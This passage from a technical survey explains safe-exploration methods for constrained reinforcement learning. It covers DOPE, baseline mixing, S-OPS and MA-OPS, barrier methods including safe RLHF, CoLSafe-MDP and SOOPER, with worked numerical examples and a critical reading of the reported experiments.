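A single margin for all policies wastes information, because the learner has more data about some policies than others. Doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration (DOPE), which Bura and colleagues published in 2022, instead uses the uncertainty of each estimate.

A learner of this kind estimates the reward and the cost of each action in each state, with an error margin that shrinks as it collects data. To stay safe, it considers only policies that would meet the limit even if costs were as high as the margins allow. Among these, it picks the policy that would be best if rewards were as high as the margins allow, which leads it to try promising actions it has rarely taken.

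Suppose a policy's estimated unsafe share is 0.10, with an error margin of 0.15. In the worst case the share is 0.25, so a limit of 0.2 rules the policy out. About four times as much data would halve the margin and lower the worst case to 0.175, which is below the limit. The learner can collect some of these data without running the policy, because other policies pass through the same states and take some of the same actions. It starts with a policy already known to be safe, then moves to policies less and less like it.

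*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, the paper that introduced SOOPER, describes DOPE as guaranteeing both safety and optimality, but only for small problems with a finite table of states. Zuo and Stradi list DOPE+, a 2025 successor, as guaranteeing zero violation in every episode. The regret of DOPE+, the total reward it loses compared with always running the best safe policy, grows like √T.

### Mixing in a safe baseline

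Pessimism can rule out a policy that the learner needs to try. In that case the learner can run the new policy in some episodes and a known safe policy, the baseline, in the rest. Let C_base be an upper bound on the baseline's expected cost and C_new an upper bound on the new policy's. If C_new is above the limit d, the learner runs the baseline with probability

P(baseline) = (C_new − d) / (C_new − C_base)

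Suppose the baseline costs 0.05, the new policy costs at most 0.5 and the limit is 0.2. Then

P(baseline) = (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.05) = 2/3

The baseline has to run two times in three, which keeps the expected cost of the mixture to at most ⅔ × 0.05 + ⅓ × 0.5 = 0.2, the limit. Once data from the new policy lower the upper bound on its expected cost to 0.3, the baseline's share falls to 40%. When the bound reaches 0.2, the learner no longer needs the baseline.

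In each episode, the learner draws one of the two policies at random and follows it to the end. The guarantee applies to the expected cost before the draw. If the learner draws the new policy, the expected cost of that episode may be as high as 0.5, so mixing is unsuitable where such an episode would be unacceptable.

The baseline's margin determines how quickly the learner can explore. Here the margin is 0.15, so the new policy runs in one episode out of three. If the baseline had a cost of 0.19 instead, the margin would be 0.01 and the new policy could run in only one episode out of 31.

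Zuo and Stradi therefore first use the baseline to look for a safer one. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, searches for policies that might have a large margin and mixes them with the current baseline so that every episode stays within the limit. Let m be the margin of the original baseline and ρ the largest margin any policy can have. Ignoring constants and logarithms, MA-OPS finds a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2 in about 1/(mρ) episodes, then uses that policy as the new baseline.

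They prove that the regret grows like

√T/ρ + 1/(mρ)

and that no algorithm that is safe in every episode can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. Keeping the original baseline gives √T/m. With m = 0.01, ρ = 0.15 and a million episodes, the two expressions are about 7,300 and 100,000. These are not predictions of actual losses, because the constants are missing, but they show how much a learner can gain by first finding a safer baseline.

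Zuo and Stradi also list a method that starts without any safe policy. It can't be safe from the first episode, but its total violation without offsetting stays below about 1/ρ⁴, up to logarithmic factors, however long it runs. This bound is much better than one that grows as √T when the run is long and ρ is not too small.

### From REPS to rewards that change

Zuo and Stradi build on a method derived from REPS. In 2013, Zimin and Neu's *Online Learning in Episodic Markovian Decision Processes by Relative Entropy Policy Search* applied the REPS update to online learning. Online learning here means that the reward may change in every episode, even in the way that is worst for the learner. Such rewards are called adversarial.

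A learner that always chooses the controller that has worked best so far does badly against an adversary. Suppose that in each episode the adversary gives a reward of 1 to one of two controllers and 0 to the other. It can always reward the controller that has earned less so far, so the learner earns nothing. Running the same controller every time could have earned a reward in about half of the episodes. Small, random steps prevent this failure, because the adversary does not know which controller the learner will draw.

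Zimin and Neu take these steps over distributions of states and actions, as REPS does. After an episode with rewards r, the new distribution p maximises

Σ p(s, a) r(s, a) − η KL(p‖q)

subject to the requirement that state visits are consistent with each other. Zimin and Neu fix the temperature η instead of the bound ε, so the information loss can vary between updates. They prove that the regret grows like √T, but they assume known transition probabilities and no safety constraint.

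S-OPS, which Stradi and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds both unknown transitions and safety. In each episode it:

1. reweights the current state-action distribution by the exponential of the latest estimated rewards;
2. moves it to the nearest distribution, measured by relative entropy, that would meet the limit if costs were as low as the data allow;
3. computes an upper bound on the expected cost of the resulting policy, assuming that costs and transitions are as bad as the data allow;
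4. mixes the policy with the safe baseline by the rule above.

The optimistic second step keeps every truly safe policy available, including the best one. It also lets through some unsafe policies, which the last two steps dilute with the baseline.

The original analysis gave a regret of order √T/m² for margins below 1. Zuo and Stradi improve this to √T/m by accounting for the baseline episodes more carefully. In the example, the baseline saves ⅔ × 0.15 = 0.1 on average, which offsets the excess of ⅓ × 0.3 = 0.1 that the new policy may add. Baseline episodes lose reward, but the learner needs many of them only while it is uncertain about the new policy, and every run of the new policy reduces that uncertainty.

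This result allows adversarial rewards but requires the costs to come from a fixed distribution. Otherwise, the learner could not use past data to judge the safety of the next episode.

### Barriers and cautious steps

The mixing rule lets the learner propose an unsafe policy and then dilutes it. A barrier method keeps the policy itself inside the limit. It maximises

J(π) + b log( d − C(π) )

where d − C is the remaining margin and b is a small positive weight. As the margin approaches zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity, so the gradient pushes the policy away from the limit. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* used this for ordinary rewards.

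In the two-controller example, the learner maximises 2 + p + b log(0.2 − 0.5p), where p is the probability of choosing the fast controller. The best choice is p = 0.4 − b. With b = 0.1, the unsafe share is 0.15 and the expected distance is 2.3 metres. With b = 0.01, they rise to 0.195 and 2.39 metres. Reducing b therefore increases the reward but leaves a smaller margin between the unsafe share and its limit of 0.2.

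A large step can jump over the safety limit despite the barrier, so the learner also needs a cap on step size. C-TRPO, described earlier, puts its barrier into the measure of step size instead of the reward.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to training language models on human judgments. The goal is to make the model more helpful while keeping its average harmlessness above a threshold. The learner receives only people's answers to yes-or-no questions, never numerical rewards or costs.

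To estimate the margin, the learner generates responses and asks several people whether each is harmless enough. It turns the share of positive answers into a score with the logistic model, a standard model of choice. If 73% say yes, the score is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The learner averages these scores and subtracts an allowance for error.

To find a direction for improvement, the method changes the model's parameters slightly in random directions, and people compare the new responses with the old ones. The old and changed models use the same random seed, so their responses are identical until the models choose different words. This greatly reduces the noise in the comparison.

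These trial changes could produce an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues therefore require every policy that generates responses to be safe, including those used only for comparison. They choose each step so that it uses at most half of the estimated margin. A margin of 0.2 could shrink to 0.1 and then 0.05, but it would never reach zero.

By the theorem, every policy stays strictly within the limits with high probability if the starting model is safe and some direction improves all nearly violated constraints at once. The guaranteed margin is c·b, where c shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints. c is at most about 0.08 for one constraint and 0.00001 for three. Halving the error in the final reward takes up to 256 times as many human judgments.

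Chen and colleagues compare their method with a primal-dual method, which adjusts a multiplier during training.

| Experiment | Unsafe policies, primal-dual | Unsafe policies, barrier method | Smallest margin, barrier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small artificial problem, less noise | 66.6% | 0 | 0.052 |
| Small artificial problem, more noise | 68.9% | 0 | 0.048 |
| Language model | 43.5% | 0 | 0.025 |

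The artificial problem has six states and three constraints, and each method ran ten times for 2,000 updates. In the language-model experiment, each method ran three times for 300 updates. The model has three billion parameters, but the researchers trained only a small adapter with eight parameters. The barrier method raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, while the primal-dual method raised it to 2.94.

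The difference in violations is large and consistent, but the experiments don't confirm the theorem. For the 2,048 responses per update in the less noisy artificial problem, the theorem's formula gives an error of at least 40 in each margin, while the starting margins were between 0.26 and 0.52. The method was safe with far less data than the theorem requires, which is encouraging, but the experiments don't show how often it would fail on other problems.

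No people took part. Other models produced the scores, and the researchers simulated the answers. With their settings, one language-model run with a single harmlessness constraint uses about 157 million simulated judgments, which is far too many to collect from people, even for eight parameters.

### Growing a certified safe set

For a rover on rough terrain to be safe at every step, every place it visits must be safe. CoLSafe-MDP, an algorithm by Murali and colleagues, assumes that the rover knows where each movement leads but not how steep the ground is.

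The rover starts in places known to be safe and measures the slope there. Suppose the limit is 29 degrees, a gradient of 0.554, and the gradient changes by at most 0.08 from one map cell to the next. If the rover's upper confidence bound on the gradient in its cell is 0.40, the gradient in the next cell should be at most 0.48, so the rover can treat that cell as safe without having visited it. If the bound were 0.50, the gradient in the next cell could reach 0.58, and the rover could not certify that cell from there.

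The algorithm also checks that the rover can get there and back through safe cells. It then sends the rover to a cell at the edge of the certified set where the slope is most uncertain, takes a new measurement and repeats. Once the uncertainty is small enough, the rover stops expanding the set and looks for reward inside it.

The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the rover never visits an unsafe cell. At each step, the proof uses the smoothness assumption to show that every newly added cell is safe if all cells in the current set are safe and the confidence intervals are correct. The guarantee fails if the slope can change faster than the assumed rate, for instance at the edge of a cliff.

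Murali and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 40 by 40 grid of real terrain data from Mars, where about a sixth of the cells were unsafe. The algorithm had no violations, while an earlier method based on Gaussian processes had one during exploration. The algorithm's exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.73 seconds for the earlier method. On a smaller artificial grid, neither method had any violations.

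One violation is too few to show that the new method is safer. The reported size of the safe set is also wrong, because the paper gives 1,979 certified cells and a 40 by 40 grid has only 1,600. The claim that the algorithm finds nearly three times as many safe cells as the earlier method is therefore unreliable for this experiment.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

Slopes on a map are easy to describe cell by cell, but a walking robot has too many possible states for this. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* introduces SOOPER, which starts with a cautious prior policy trained in a simulator or from recorded data. The learner explores with its own policy and switches to the prior policy before it can exceed the cost limit.

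At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the prior. If the total is below d, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, it switches to the prior.

Suppose the limit is 10 and costs are not discounted. The robot has incurred a cost of 6, and the estimated cost of taking its next action and then following the prior is 3. The total is 9, so it takes the action. Later, it has incurred 7 and the estimate is 3.5. The total of 10.5 exceeds the limit, so the robot follows the prior instead.

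The estimate comes from a learned model of the robot's dynamics. SOOPER adds a penalty to the predicted cost wherever the model is uncertain. The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. It assumes that the prior policy is safe in every environment consistent with the initial knowledge, that the dynamics are smooth, and that the model's error bars are valid.

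The learner also has to become less dependent on the prior. It trains its own policy inside the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the prior would take over. The learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would still have earned, so it benefits from avoiding the switch only when it can earn more than the prior. In tests without this early ending, the learner kept triggering the prior and incurring high costs. The learner also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states. These visits improve the model, which reduces the uncertainty penalty and allows more actions.

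A second theorem bounds the regret over all N episodes by a term of order G^3.5 √N, where G measures how much the learner can still find out about the dynamics. The bound grows more slowly than N only if G grows very slowly, as it does for sufficiently smooth dynamics.

The safety theorem can require a very large penalty. The penalty is 5,940 times the model's uncertainty when γ = 0.99, there are four state variables, costs are at most 1 per step, the noise level is 0.1 and error bars are two standard deviations wide. With these values, an uncertainty of 0.01 in a single step would add 59 to the predicted cost, when the highest possible total is 100. The experiments treat the size of the penalty as a setting to choose, so they do not fully meet the theorem's conditions.

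The researchers ran SOOPER five times on each of five simulated tasks whose physics differed from those the prior policy had trained on, and they report no violations. SOOPER earned at least as much reward as every other method that met the limit. In a further test, it stayed within the limit when random disturbances changed each action by up to 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1.

A real remote-controlled race car was also trained to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five learning runs, it roughly doubled the reward of its prior policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout. This is stronger evidence than simulation alone, and it covers more hardware runs than the single one reported for the pallet robot.

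In these experiments, a violation means a measured cost above the limit. The simulated results are averages over 128 trajectories, which can hide individual accidents. The race car's cost depends on its kinetic energy when it hits a tyre, so a gentle hit can stay within the limit. The results support the guarantee about expected cost, but they do not show that the car avoided all collisions.

### Which guarantees constrained REPS meets

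Pecka and colleagues do not prove any of the five guarantees for constrained REPS, but it would meet all of them under ideal conditions. If the starting policy meets the safety level, the estimates are exact, and the learner can represent every distribution it computes, then every update has a solution and every new policy is within the limit.

Sampling error alone is enough to break this. With 150 rollouts per update and no safety margin, about half of the policies exceed the limit, and the average excess over all updates is about 0.013, counting policies within the limit as zero. Constrained REPS would have roughly zero violation on average if policies below the limit could offset those above it. It would not meet the stronger guarantees, which don't allow offsetting, because the total violation would grow in proportion to the number of updates unless the batches got larger.

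In practice, the method also has optimisation bias and errors from fitting a Gaussian. In the simulated pallet runs, mean safety was below the required level most of the time, so the published results do not support a claim of zero violation, even on average.

The mixing rule could improve this without changing the update. The learner can keep an older policy that has passed a safety test and draw controllers from it in some trials. If the old policy's unsafe share is at most 0.10 and the new one's is at most 0.35, the old policy has to run in at least 60% of trials to meet a limit of 0.2. Even with no data on the new policy, when its unsafe share has to be taken as 1, the learner can run the new policy in one trial out of nine.

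Mixing also helps satisfy the information-loss bound. If the old policy produced the data, a mixture that uses that policy 60% of the time has at most 40% of the new policy's information loss. The learner would still need a reliable upper bound for the old policy, and the error probabilities of repeated tests would add up. Nobody appears to have tested this combination on a robot.

The simulator check is meant to keep every trial on the real robot safe, which is stricter than any of the five guarantees. In the two-button example, the simulator would have to predict correctly which button is fatal. A cautious simulator that could not distinguish them would reject both, and the robot would stay where it is.
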